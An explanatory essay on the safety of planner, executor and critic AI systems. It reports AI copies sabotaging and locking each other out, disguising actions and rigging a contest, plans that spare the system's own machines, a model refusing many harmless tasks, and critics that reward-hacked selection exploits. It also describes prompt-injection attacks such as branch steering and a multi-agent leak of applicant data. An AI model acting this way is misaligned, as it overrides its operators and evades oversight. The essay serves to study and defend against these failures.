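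So far this is only a list of plans, and nobody has chosen or acted on one. But an honest planner asked for a plan that would work will probably return a harmful one. Wentworth therefore argues that the danger comes from searching for a powerful plan, whether or not the system searching wants anything.

One could read the plans and reject the harmful ones. Wentworth thinks people who suggest this imagine 100 plans, perhaps half of them reasonable, but he expects good plans to be extremely rare. Arnold adds that readers might fail to recognize a harmful plan, and that training the planner to produce only plans that look reasonable might make harmful ones harder to recognize.

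Readers of the dialogue disagreed about how much the rarity of good plans matters. If one plan in 100 is good, picking it out takes log₂ 100, or about 7 bits of information. If one in ten billion is good, it takes about 33 bits. One reader thought this was no great obstacle, because people could train a model to imitate their judgments and use it to guide the search. Another objected that judging a plan might take ten hours. Judging ten billion plans would then take more than 11 million years, so the people training the model might never see a good example to reward.

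The first reader answered that people needn't wait for a good plan, because they can rank bad ones and mark which parts are wrong. Researchers had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two attempts looked more like one. Ranking plans works if people can tell which is better, and that is easier with backflips than with plans whose harm is several steps away.

### Narrow domains

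Ngo replied to the dialogue by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a grandmaster at chess to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form for each task, but it is wrong for chess, because chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing resources. So the argument needs a further premise about which tasks are dangerous, and the dialogue doesn't include one. Ngo guessed that the argument also failed for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

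According to this reply, a useful planner doesn't have to search among plans that affect the whole world. A chess program searches among legal moves and predicts board positions. Drugging the opponent would improve its chances, but the search can't include that option because it isn't a legal move.

Yudkowsky accepted some of this. In the 2021 chat, he thought it plausible that people could build a superhuman theorem prover that wasn't an agent. He also allowed that an AI might be good at designing nanomachines without being superhuman at manipulating people, but he didn't expect training to produce such an AI by default.

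Current planners are general models, so their training doesn't give them this protection. A designer can still restrict what a plan can contain. If the scaffold accepts only five operations on named machines, no plan can include a letter to the finance director. But if the plan also has a free-text field for explaining the steps, the planner can put the letter there.

### Why a full plan may be too large to write down

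In a comment on Arnold's dialogue, Soares argued that a planner usually can't write a full plan in advance, because the plan has to specify what to do for the different ways things could turn out. Suppose a plan involves ten observations, each with four possible results. There are 4 situations to plan for after the first observation, 16 after the second, and 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 after the tenth. Writing one line of instructions for each of those 1,048,576 situations would fill about 21,000 pages at 50 lines a page. With twenty observations, there would be about 1.1 trillion situations.

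Working out a full plan might be harder than writing it down. In scientific research, a surprising result can force people to rethink the subject before they know what to try next. A planner writing a full plan would have to do that rethinking for every possible result, although only one will occur.

A reasoner is a component that observes what happens and works out the next step. It has to deal only with the ten results that actually occur, so Soares described reasoners as a way of compressing plans. The short instruction "Do some experiments and think about the results" can replace the whole tree if there is a reasoner to carry it out.

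Soares concluded that a planner facing a hard, uncertain task can return one of four things:

- It reports that it found no plan.
- It runs out of memory or time.
- It returns a plan that includes running a reasoner.
- It asks for each observation as it comes in, and returns only the next action.

If a plan includes a reasoner, people have to make sure the reasoner is safe. The same is true of the planner if it chooses each action as observations come in, because it is then in effect directing events.

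Planner/executor systems commonly replan when an executor reports a problem, and their plans commonly contain steps that an agent has to interpret. Such steps are the most direct way to build a goal into a plan. If a step specifies an action, such as "Shrink machine 14", an executor that follows it literally will stop if the cloud provider refuses. If the step instead specifies a result, such as "Bring the bill below $70,000", the planner has passed on a goal without acting on it. The executor then has to look for another way when the first one fails, which is what the test for goal-directed behavior checks for.

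Some plans are much shorter than the number of possible branches would suggest, because many branches call for the same action. If a company resizes ten machines and might get one of four responses for each, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations, but the instruction "if anything goes wrong, skip that machine and continue" covers them all. On this argument, a useful plan doesn't have to contain a reasoner. However, the system may miss its savings target, since the rule doesn't include finding savings elsewhere.

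Other readers tested the idea on chess. One suggested that a coach might write instructions good enough to beat a particular expert once. Another searched game records for an opening in which the opponent's replies were easy to predict. The six expected replies had frequencies of 73%, 72%, 83%, 100%, 55% and 85%, so the chance of getting all of them was only about 20%. An instruction book that relies on predicted moves soon fails even in chess, which is far simpler than a business.

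Soares conceded that some plans for chess can probably do without a full reasoner, and that there are many degrees of compression in between. He had also allowed that a cure for cancer might need only a huge amount of fast trial and error. But he still held that people learn little about an AI's safety from knowing that it only generates plans. They also need to know what kind of thinking the plan will set off, and why that thinking would lead to good results.

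### Scientist AI

The fixed-predictor rule requires a predictor that has no preference about how people respond to it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has proposed a design for such a predictor, called Scientist AI. In the 2025 version, Bengio and colleagues say that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness, by which they mean preferring one outcome to another. They try to keep the intelligence, limit the system's actions to giving probabilities, and remove the preferences.

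Scientist AI has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories that explain the data and weights each by its fit and simplicity. A theory's prior weight halves with every extra bit needed to state it. The inference machine estimates the probability of a possible answer to a question by averaging over the theories. Training compares these estimates with a fixed target and never rewards an answer for what happens after someone reads it. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next.

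The Scientist AI proposal rejects a different premise, that a system that predicts the consequences of actions well must choose its own outputs for their consequences. Scientist AI is supposed to predict what agents will do, including deceptive ones, without acting like an agent itself.

A system trained only to make accurate predictions can still influence what happens. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it predicts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money in, and the bank survives. Both predictions would be accurate, so rewarding only accuracy could leave the system to determine whether the bank fails. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking questions on the assumption that the output has no influence, for instance because it is deleted immediately. But if that assumption contradicts the system's information,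 the probability it is asked to estimate may be undefined, and any answer will then satisfy the training objective.

They also argue that theories with hidden agendas will be unlikely, since an agenda that adds ten bits to a theory's description divides its prior weight by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This is a reason to trust the theories more than the network that approximates them, because the network could have unwanted tendencies of its own. They acknowledge that the threat needs more research.

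A newer version addresses the network. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require "consequence-invariant" training. No update to the predictor, and no choice between saved versions of it, may depend on what happened after people used its predictions. They then prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

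Pr(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when predictors are grouped by their distance from the training target. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

These numbers are illustrative, because the paper doesn't measure R or C. It argues that R is small because a dangerous predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards this. The theorem is therefore only as reassuring as these two arguments. They seem reasonable for harms that need many coordinated errors, but the theorem doesn't cover a plan that does damage because of one honest mistake.

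Using either version as a planner brings back much of the original problem. The 2025 paper warns that asking for plans could reintroduce the risks of agents, because picking plans likely to succeed may resemble maximizing a reward. It also warns that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. Soares's planner directs events one step at a time through this same loop. The 2026 paper does not address the safety of agentic scaffolds built around the predictor, or of several predictors interacting.

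*AI Safety* (2026) describes a division in which the predictor only forecasts the consequences of plans that another component proposes. For example, an agentic scaffold might propose installing a software patch, and the predictor would forecast what would happen. The predictor can help block a bad proposal, but it can't rate a plan that the other component never proposes.

Most planners in current products are language models trained on human writing and then rewarded for finishing tasks, so they don't meet the 2026 paper's conditions. The paper's predictor would not start from such a model, and the process for preparing its data exists only as a list of requirements.

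### The rules applied to the cloud bill

Suppose the planner in the cloud-bill example has four candidate plans for cutting the $100,000 monthly bill, and the company scores plans only by the money they save. The figures below are invented.

| Plan | Savings from its steps | Savings including readers' reactions | Chance of approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trim: shrink idle machines and delete duplicate files | $30,000 | $30,000 | 80% |
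| Purge: do the same, and delete old backups that the company must keep by law | $36,000 | $36,000 | 75% |
| Alarm: shrink a few machines, and exaggerate future prices so that managers cancel a product | $12,000 | $45,000 | 60% |
| Boast: shrink a few machines, and promise savings of $35,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | 95% |

The outcome rule selects Alarm, the approval rule selects Boast, and the fixed-predictor rule selects Purge. None of them selects Trim, the plan the company would want if it understood all four.

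If the company subtracts $50,000 from the score of any plan that deletes records it must keep, Purge falls to −$14,000 and the fixed-predictor rule selects Trim. The other two rules make the same choices as before, because the new penalty doesn't apply to exaggerated prices or false promises. The fixed-predictor rule has an advantage here, but only after the company has thought of the records and included them in the score.

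The rules also help explain why the plans kept sparing the machines the system runs on. Suppose switching those machines off would save $3,000 a month, or $36,000 over a year. Leaving them on would let the system find another $2,000 of monthly savings by the end of each month, which over the year adds up to $2,000 × (11 + 10 + … + 1), or $132,000. The outcome rule therefore favors leaving the machines on, although nobody gave the system a goal of protecting itself. The fixed-predictor rule does too, because the gain comes from carrying out the plan and not from showing it. Under the approval rule, the machines stay on if the critic accepts the claim that they are essential.

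If the company scores only the first month, switching the machines off saves $3,000 and leaving them on saves nothing, so the plan chosen under either the outcome rule or the fixed-predictor rule is to switch them off. A planner that kept finding ways to leave them on under that score would be selecting plans for something the company hadn't asked for.

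## The executor: what happens between the plan and the action

Even a careful plan leaves things undecided. The instruction "Shrink machine 14" doesn't specify what to do if the cloud provider refuses, or if the machine turns out to be busier than it looked from the bill. The executor has to handle such surprises or stop, and how it handles them determines how much of the planning stays with the planner.

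### Two executors for the same plan

A fixed program sends the provider one request to shrink machine 14. If the request fails, the program does whatever its author wrote for that case, which is usually to stop or skip to the next step. Like James's iron filings, it fails the test for goal-directed behavior because it doesn't find another way to reach the goal when the first is blocked.

A trained model can interpret vague wording, try something else after an error, and revise its next steps. Each time, it decides something the planner left open. In the cloud-bill example, these decisions can be important even though the executor's permissions are narrow.

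| What happens | Fixed program | Trained executor | Decision it takes over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A step says to delete the backups in one storage area that nobody needs | Can't run the step without a list | Chooses the backups | Which records the company can lose |
| The provider won't shrink a database while it is running | Reports the error | Stops the database, shrinks it and restarts it | Whether the savings justify an interruption |
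| Shrinking a machine saves $400 instead of the expected $1,000 | Goes on to the next step | Shrinks the machine again | How slow the service may become |

All three repairs are within the executor's permissions. The critic approved the steps but didn't review these choices, because they weren't in the plan. The second row shows that even a step specifying an action can give the executor a goal, if training has taught it to complete steps despite errors. Recovering from an error is small-scale goal-directed behavior, and it is also the main reason to use a trained executor.

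The company could instead send every surprise back to the planner. If each step of a 40-step plan has a 10% chance of a surprise, the chance of getting through all 40 without one is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, so a program that stops at the first surprise will almost never finish. The planner would handle four surprises per run on average. Sending surprises back keeps the decisions with the planner and lets the critic review them, but it takes longer. The planner would also read error messages and other text from outside the system, which creates a security problem.

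A fixed program carries out a bad step as readily as a good one. If the plan deletes backups that the company must keep by law, the program deletes them. A trained executor might recognize the problem and refuse, but it might also refuse harmless steps. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, such as handling email and booking travel. They suspect that the model associated the test environment, built to study attacks, with misuse.

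### Fixing the plan before reading any data

Web pages, documents and error messages contain text that other people wrote, and some of it may be addressed to the model. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in such text and the model follows it as though it came from the user. An agent that chooses each action after reading the result of the previous one is exposed to this attack at every step.

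In the form of plan-then-execute that Del Rosario and colleagues recommend, outside data can't change a plan once the planner has finished it. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity. It protects the choice of steps but not the data those steps handle. Suppose the plan is to find a company report on the web, summarize it and email the summary to the chief executive. Someone who controls the web page can get misleading text into that email, but can't make the system send another one.

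CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, enforces this property with two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line. It works as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a complete program in the language Python, including any branches and loops.
2. The interpreter runs the program. It stores what the tools return in variables, and the privileged model never sees their contents.
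3. When the program has to make sense of some text, such as finding the total on an invoice, it calls a quarantined model. This model reads the text and returns a value, but it can't use the tools that act on the world.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks any rules the company has set, such as a ban on emailing private data to outsiders.

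In the cloud-bill example, the planner reads the itemized bill before it plans. CaMeL treats whatever a tool returns as untrusted, so under CaMeL the planner would have to write its program without seeing the bill, using a rule such as "halve the size of every machine with an average load below 10%". An instruction to delete backups, hidden in a machine's description, could not cause a deletion because the program would contain no deletion step. But if someone falsified the load figures, the program would shrink a busy machine.

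Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this kind of attack branch steering, because the attacker chooses among branches that the planner has already written. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Because many websites show cookie notices, the agents' plans usually included a branch for dismissing one. A fake cookie notice inside an advertisement sent the agent to a website the attacker chose.

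The guarantee also doesn't automatically extend from one agent to a group. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants from a database containing a hidden instruction. The agent that read the database and the orchestrator both kept to their plans. But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The system followed the hidden instruction even though all three agents obeyed their own rules.

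The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and having the interpreter reject any instruction that contains tool output. They ran 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL on its own, and none with the separate channels.

### What a fixed plan costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured how many harmless tasks the agents completed with and without CaMeL. They used one set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, such as finding the sensors relevant to an overheating compressor, and another of 97 tasks involving email, banking, workplace chat and travel. In both sets, an orchestrator delegated work to specialized subagents, and in the CaMeL runs every agent used CaMeL.

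| Model | Industrial tasks, without CaMeL | Industrial tasks, with CaMeL | Office and travel tasks, without CaMeL | Office and travel tasks, with CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

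The average loss was about 22 percentage points on the industrial tasks and 24 on the others. The researchers set no security rules, so the losses come from the design and not from blocked commands. They found that stronger models tend to lose less, although Fable 5 lost 21 points on the industrial tasks and the much older GPT-4.1 lost 17. Refusals lower both of Fable 5's success rates on the office and travel tasks. On the 45 tasks left after excluding refusals, its success rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

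Most of the failures occurred because the planner had committed to a program before seeing the data. Sometimes a result showed that the task needed another action, which an ordinary agent would have taken. In other runs, a subagent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The orchestrator's program continued with the wrong data because it had no check for this.

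Results for single agents vary more. Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that the original system completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, from which Peters-Gill and colleagues made their office and travel tasks. But *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defense, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks (30%) and that none of the 629 attacks on it succeeded. The security result seems robust, but the number of tasks completed depends heavily on the model and on how well the software around it suits the design.

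Operating a computer by sight is a harder test, because the planner has to prepare for whatever might be on the screen. The plans in Foerster and colleagues' study averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo. About half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran. Given up to five attempts at each task, the system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen solved 62 (57%) of the 109 tasks that the unprotected agent had solved. On a single attempt, it solved 31 (28%).

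These plans suggest that Soares was only partly right that a full plan is too large to write down. Forty branches are far fewer than the million situations in the earlier calculation, so planners can evidently compress a lot. They do this in part by reusing general routines, such as looking at the screen and checking a prediction before acting. One version of the system solved 11 of 60 tasks in three attempts without instructions to plan this way, and 35 with them. But the plans still miss many situations that an agent responding to the screen handles easily.

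### Why the guarantee does not cover a harmful plan

CaMeL limits what can influence the plan. Let u be the user's request, e the descriptions of the tools, d the data that the tools return, and w the planner's weights. The steps of an ordinary agent depend on all four. Under CaMeL, the program depends on only three of them:

program = f(u, e, w)

Removing d keeps attackers from using the data to add steps to the plan. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL assumes the user's request, u, is harmless. CaMeL makes a similar assumption about w, since its designers trust the privileged model. If training left that model with a tendency to protect certain machines, the tendency can shape the program, which the interpreter will run exactly as written. The plan Purge satisfies control-flow integrity even though it deletes legally required backups.

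The interpreter's rules can do more. If the company forbids deleting backups less than seven years old, the interpreter will block any command to delete one, whatever the reason for it. But someone has to think of the rule first, as with the penalty that ruled out Purge. Such a rule would also work with an ordinary agent if the scaffold enforced it.

Fixing the plan gives people or software a complete program to inspect before anything runs. The executor can't add commands later, so an aim that nobody assigned can only be pursued through the commands already there. A simple search will find every deletion command. This supports the weak claim that separation makes unwanted aims easier to notice. Inspection helps less when the program has 40 branches and a model's answer determines which one runs, because the inspector then has to predict that answer.

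### Whether models execute the plans they declare

Most planner/executor systems constrain the executor less than CaMeL does. They put the plan in the executor's context and rely on the model to follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, September 2026) tested how often models do. A model chose one of four kinds of plan and wrote one for the task, then received that plan and worked in an ordinary agent loop. A rule-based program compared the model's actions with the plan. A run counted as following the plan if it included every step the program could check, in the declared order, even with other actions in between.

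The researchers used three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and repeated every test three times. The share of runs that followed the plan depended on the model and the tasks:

- 22–27% on household chores in a text-based simulation
- 28–45% on Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites
- 12–25% on fixing software bugs
- 42–68% on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites

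The paper's summary gives 22–45% for the first three sets of tasks, which leaves out Gemma's 12% on software bugs.

Longer plans were followed less often, partly because they have more steps to miss. An executor that followed each step with a probability of 0.87 would complete 50% of five-step plans and 38% of seven-step plans. On the household chores, Gemma's rate fell much more steeply, from 50% of plans with four or five steps to 5% of those with six or seven.

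The percentages are rough, however. Two people judged 100 of the household runs, and the researchers measured agreement using kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.31 and 0.34 between the program and each person, and only 0.35 between the two people. Even people can't easily tell whether an agent has followed a plan, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise an executor by comparing its actions with its plan.

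Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied why agents depart from plans. They analyzed 21,120 attempts by four older models to fix software bugs under eight versions of a plan. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduced the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. People had written the plan, and the software did not enforce it.

The researchers scored each attempt on three measures: how many of the planned phases appeared, how many appeared in the right order, and how well the agent avoided phases outside the plan. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, which is the cube root of their product. An agent that found the code and patched it without writing any tests would get 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for avoiding extra phases, or about 0.63 overall.

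Habits from training explain many of the departures from the plan. When the researchers removed the plan entirely, the agents still carried out parts of it. When they removed only the instruction to reproduce the bug, two of the models, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, often reproduced it anyway. Devstral-small also kept reproducing bugs first when the plan put patching first. Like the useless key in Arghal and colleagues' experiment, these habits are only weak evidence of a goal, because nobody put an obstacle in the agents' way.

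Liu and colleagues also suspected that agents lose track of a plan as their context fills with files and error messages. Repeating the plan every five steps improved the success rate of all four models, which fits this explanation.

Some departures from the plan were useful. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing easy bugs, whose location was often already in the description. In other cases, a model followed the plan, wrote a faulty test and kept changing its patch to pass it. For each model, there were between 4 and 16 bugs that it solved consistently without a plan but not with one. Overall, though, all four models solved more bugs with a plan.

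A designer can make the software enforce the order of the steps, leaving less to the model. Oota and colleagues built four such executors, one for each kind of plan. DeepSeek-V4 succeeded on 48% of the household chores when the plan was put in its context. With an executor that never revised its plan, the success rate was 56%. It was 63% with one that revised the plan after each step, and 84% with one that divided the task into subgoals for separate workers. The fourth executor reached 92%, but it tried several plans and kept the best attempt, so some of its lead came from having more tries.

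The gains were smaller on software bugs, where the best of the four executors raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 36% to 44%. For the other two models, the executor that never revised its plan did better on bugs than the one that revised it after each step. So enforcing a plan often improves performance. CaMeL's large losses probably come more from having to write the plan without seeing any data than from following a fixed order.

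These departures matter for containment even when they are harmless. If the critic approves a plan and the executor then does something else, the critic hasn't reviewed what the executor did. Enforcing the order of steps only partly solves this, because the workers still choose how to achieve each subgoal.

### Three executors with incompatible orders

An executor can also follow its order too persistently. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which three copies of the same model each received an order to rewrite the same server software on a machine they could all reach. Each order named a different programming language, and none of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic observed them for four hours per episode and ran 120 episodes for each model it tested. It based the setup on behavior it had seen in real use.

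Every model soon treated the others' changes as deliberate interference, and the conflict escalated to sabotage. The copies undid one another's work, tried to shut one another out of the machine and sometimes disguised their actions. Nobody had asked for this, but it served the assigned goal, since a copy could hardly finish its rewrite while two others kept replacing it.

The models differed more in how the conflict ended. Anthropic counted an episode as a truce if all three copies agreed on a resolution, for instance by standing down. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, including some in which one copy first won by force and then reversed what it had done. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one copy locking out the others or never reached a settlement.

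Copies that reached a truce didn't always return the decision to people either. In many successful episodes they cleaned up, explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers gave up their orders. The copy working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust. The contest stopped the sabotage, but the copies had made a decision that belonged to whoever had issued the orders.

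The experiment shows what can go wrong when an executor receives a narrow order without knowing its purpose. An executor told only to produce a Rust version cannot judge whether another version would serve the company just as well, so anyone producing a different version is an obstacle to it. If it knew that the company wanted a faster server, it could see that the three orders were competing attempts to provide one. Narrow orders are common in divided systems, and an order may also lose limits from the original request as it passes between models.

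Anthropic didn't run a version in which the copies knew the purpose, so the experiment can't show how much that knowledge would have helped. Copies of Mythos 5 had equally narrow orders and nearly always reached a truce, which suggests that the model matters too.

The experiment also isn't evidence that executors develop goals of their own, because people assigned all three goals and made them incompatible. The copies overstepped reasonable limits in pursuing those goals, and they were also full agents with broad access to the shared machine. In the cloud-bill example, suppose the finance department's executor is ordered to shrink a database and the engineers' executor is ordered to enlarge it. If the scaffold lets them only resize the database, they may undo each other's changes repeatedly, but neither can lock the other out.

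## The critic: how much a trained reviewer can stop

A company can't count on the executor to notice that an order is harmful, so it might put a critic between the planner and the executor. The critic reads each plan, and only the plans it approves run. How much this protects the company depends on how often the critic approves harmful plans, and on whether the rest of the system makes it do so more often.

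### A round of review

In the cloud-bill example, one round works as follows:

1. The planner writes a plan, and the scaffold sends it to the critic along with the company's request and written rules.
2. The critic approves the plan, rejects it or gives it a score, and may add comments.
3. The scaffold sends an approved plan to the executor. It returns a rejected plan to the planner, usually with the critic's reasons, and the planner writes another.
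4. If the critic rejects too many versions, the scaffold stops the job or asks a person.

The critic has enough information to catch Purge, the plan that deletes backups the company must keep, because the rules mention those backups. But its only evidence that certain machines are essential is still the planner's claim.

Some critics review work in progress instead. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trains a small critic to read a coding agent's run every few steps, point out major errors and give one or two sentences of guidance on each. Its prompt forbids it to suggest exact commands, so the coding agent still decides how to act on the advice.

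Rejections can be wrong too. In one run from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic checked a proposed solution to a grid puzzle. It worked out the correct rule and predicted the same ninth row as the proposer, but misread a 6 in the proposer's row as a 7 and rejected the solution. When the proposer quoted the row again, the critic repeated its mistake. Somebody has to be able to overrule errors like this, but whoever can overrule the critic can also let a harmful plan through.

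### What the error rates imply

Suppose 5% of the planner's plans are harmful, and the critic passes 10% of the harmful plans and 90% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 plans, it passes 5 of the 50 harmful ones and 855 of the 950 sound ones, so about 0.6% of the passed plans are harmful.

The company could add a second critic and run only the plans that both approve. If the second critic's mistakes are independent of the first's, the two together pass 10% of 10%, or 1%, of harmful plans. If the second repeats 60% of the first's mistakes, they pass 6%.

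| Review | Harmful plans passed, of 50 | Sound plans passed, of 950 | Harmful share of passed plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| One critic | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |
| Two critics, independent mistakes | 0.5 | 770 | 0.06% |
| Two critics, 60% of mistakes repeated | 3 | 817 | 0.4% |

The overlapping critic still helps, since it stops two of the five harmful plans that got past the first. But it provides far less protection than a company would expect from multiplying the two error rates.

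A small risk per plan also adds up, so a company that runs 200 plans approved by a single critic has about a 69% chance of running at least one harmful plan. A critic like this supports the weak claim that separation makes harm rarer, but it can't establish the strong claim.

These figures assume that the critic reviews each plan only once. If the planner rewords a rejected harmful plan and the critic has an independent 10% chance of passing each version, the plan has a 41% chance of passing within five attempts. Nearly every sound plan also passes by then, so the harmful share of passed plans rises from 0.6% to about 2.1%. The critic may do better if it has access to its earlier rejections of similar plans, but it may do worse if the planner can learn from its comments exactly which sentence to remove.

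### Measured error rates

Real critics are often much worse than the invented one. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. Each wrong piece had a correct counterpart that the same model wrote for the same request. Seven of the reviewers accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6, were stricter but rejected 41–58% of the correct code.

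No reviewer's acceptance rate was more than 15 percentage points higher for correct code than for wrong code. If 5% of submitted code were wrong, a critic that passed 92% of correct code and 77% of wrong code would reduce the wrong share to only 4.2% of accepted code. A critic that passed 42% of correct code and 27% of wrong code would reduce it to 3.3%, but would reject more than half of the correct code. The reviewers might have done better with more information about each request.

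Mathematical proofs are also hard to check. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) counted a rejection as correct only if the model also gave the right reason. By this standard, the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, caught 55.8% of bad proofs. Two smaller models accepted more than 95% of good proofs but caught only about a third of the bad ones. When rejections counted regardless of the reason, the average share of bad proofs caught rose by 12.3 percentage points, so some correct rejections were partly luck.

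By contrast, in *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot and then judged its own actions. It approved only 19 of the 264 actions (7%) that people had labeled as failures. This is evidence that a model isn't always lenient when judging its own work. But the model was judging finished actions, and seeing that a robot has dropped a cup is probably easier than predicting that a plan will make it drop one.

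### Choosing the critic's favorite

So far the critic has only approved or rejected plans. A system can instead have the planner write n plans and run the one the critic scores highest, a method called best-of-n. This makes the critic's mistakes matter more, since the chosen plan may be a bad one that the critic overrates.

Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful but gets a higher score from the critic than any sound plan. If the system picks a plan at random, the chance of running such a plan is 0.1%. If it runs the best-scoring of 100 plans, the chance is 9.5%, and with 1,000 plans it is 63%. The critic is equally accurate in all three cases, but a larger search is more likely to include a harmful plan that it misjudges, and the system then runs that plan because it has the highest score.

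If the company uses the critic only as a filter and picks at random among the plans that pass, this doesn't happen. In the earlier example, the harmful share stays at 0.6% however many plans the planner writes, but the company gives up the benefit of running the best plan.

Researchers measure how strongly a system selects by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far the selected plans differ, as a distribution, from what the planner usually writes. Let u be a plan's rank by score among the planner's usual output, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Without selection, every rank is equally likely. With best-of-n, the winner has rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 plans must all score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the winning plans:

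log n + (n − 1) × E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n for the winner. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 1.4 for 10 plans, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. The density never exceeds n, so best-of-n can make any kind of plan at most n times as common. For example, if a kind of plan makes up 0.1% of the planner's output, it can be chosen at most 10% of the time from 100 plans.

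Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as selection gets stronger. They let a large model stand in for human judgment, trained smaller models to imitate its preferences, and used the smaller models to select answers. The true score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain R in the true score closely followed

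R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the critic. The gain peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the selected answers are no better than unselected ones. The researchers found this formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger critics and critics trained on more data gave better results. Surprisingly, a larger model writing the answers didn't exploit the critic any more than a smaller one did.

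Later work explains how much selection a critic can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the gain can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in true quality, K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the critic, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds the second term, further selection can't raise the limit and may favor answers the critic overrates. Since K is roughly log n, the number of plans worth comparing grows about in proportion to the amount of training data.

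The benefit grows much more slowly than the amount of data, M. In the experiments, the best true score closely followed √log M as M rose from 600 to 300,000. That 500-fold increase in data raises √log M by only 40%.

But a decline isn't inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the true score can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), results rose and then fell under ordinary best-of-n, but kept improving with n when the system penalized candidates unfamiliar to the critic. Developers can also draw at random from the candidates, with better odds for higher scores. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), this helped robot control modestly, but no single setting worked best for every kind of error.

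### How often models make the same mistakes

It is realistic to assume that a second critic repeats 60% of the first's mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but when one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times as often as if their mistakes were independent. On a set of safety questions, where the models were less accurate, this happened 72% of the time.

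They also calculated how many independent judges a group is worth. A group of n judges with an average error correlation of ρ is worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The correlation among these three was 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4. The two overlapping critics in the table have the same correlation.

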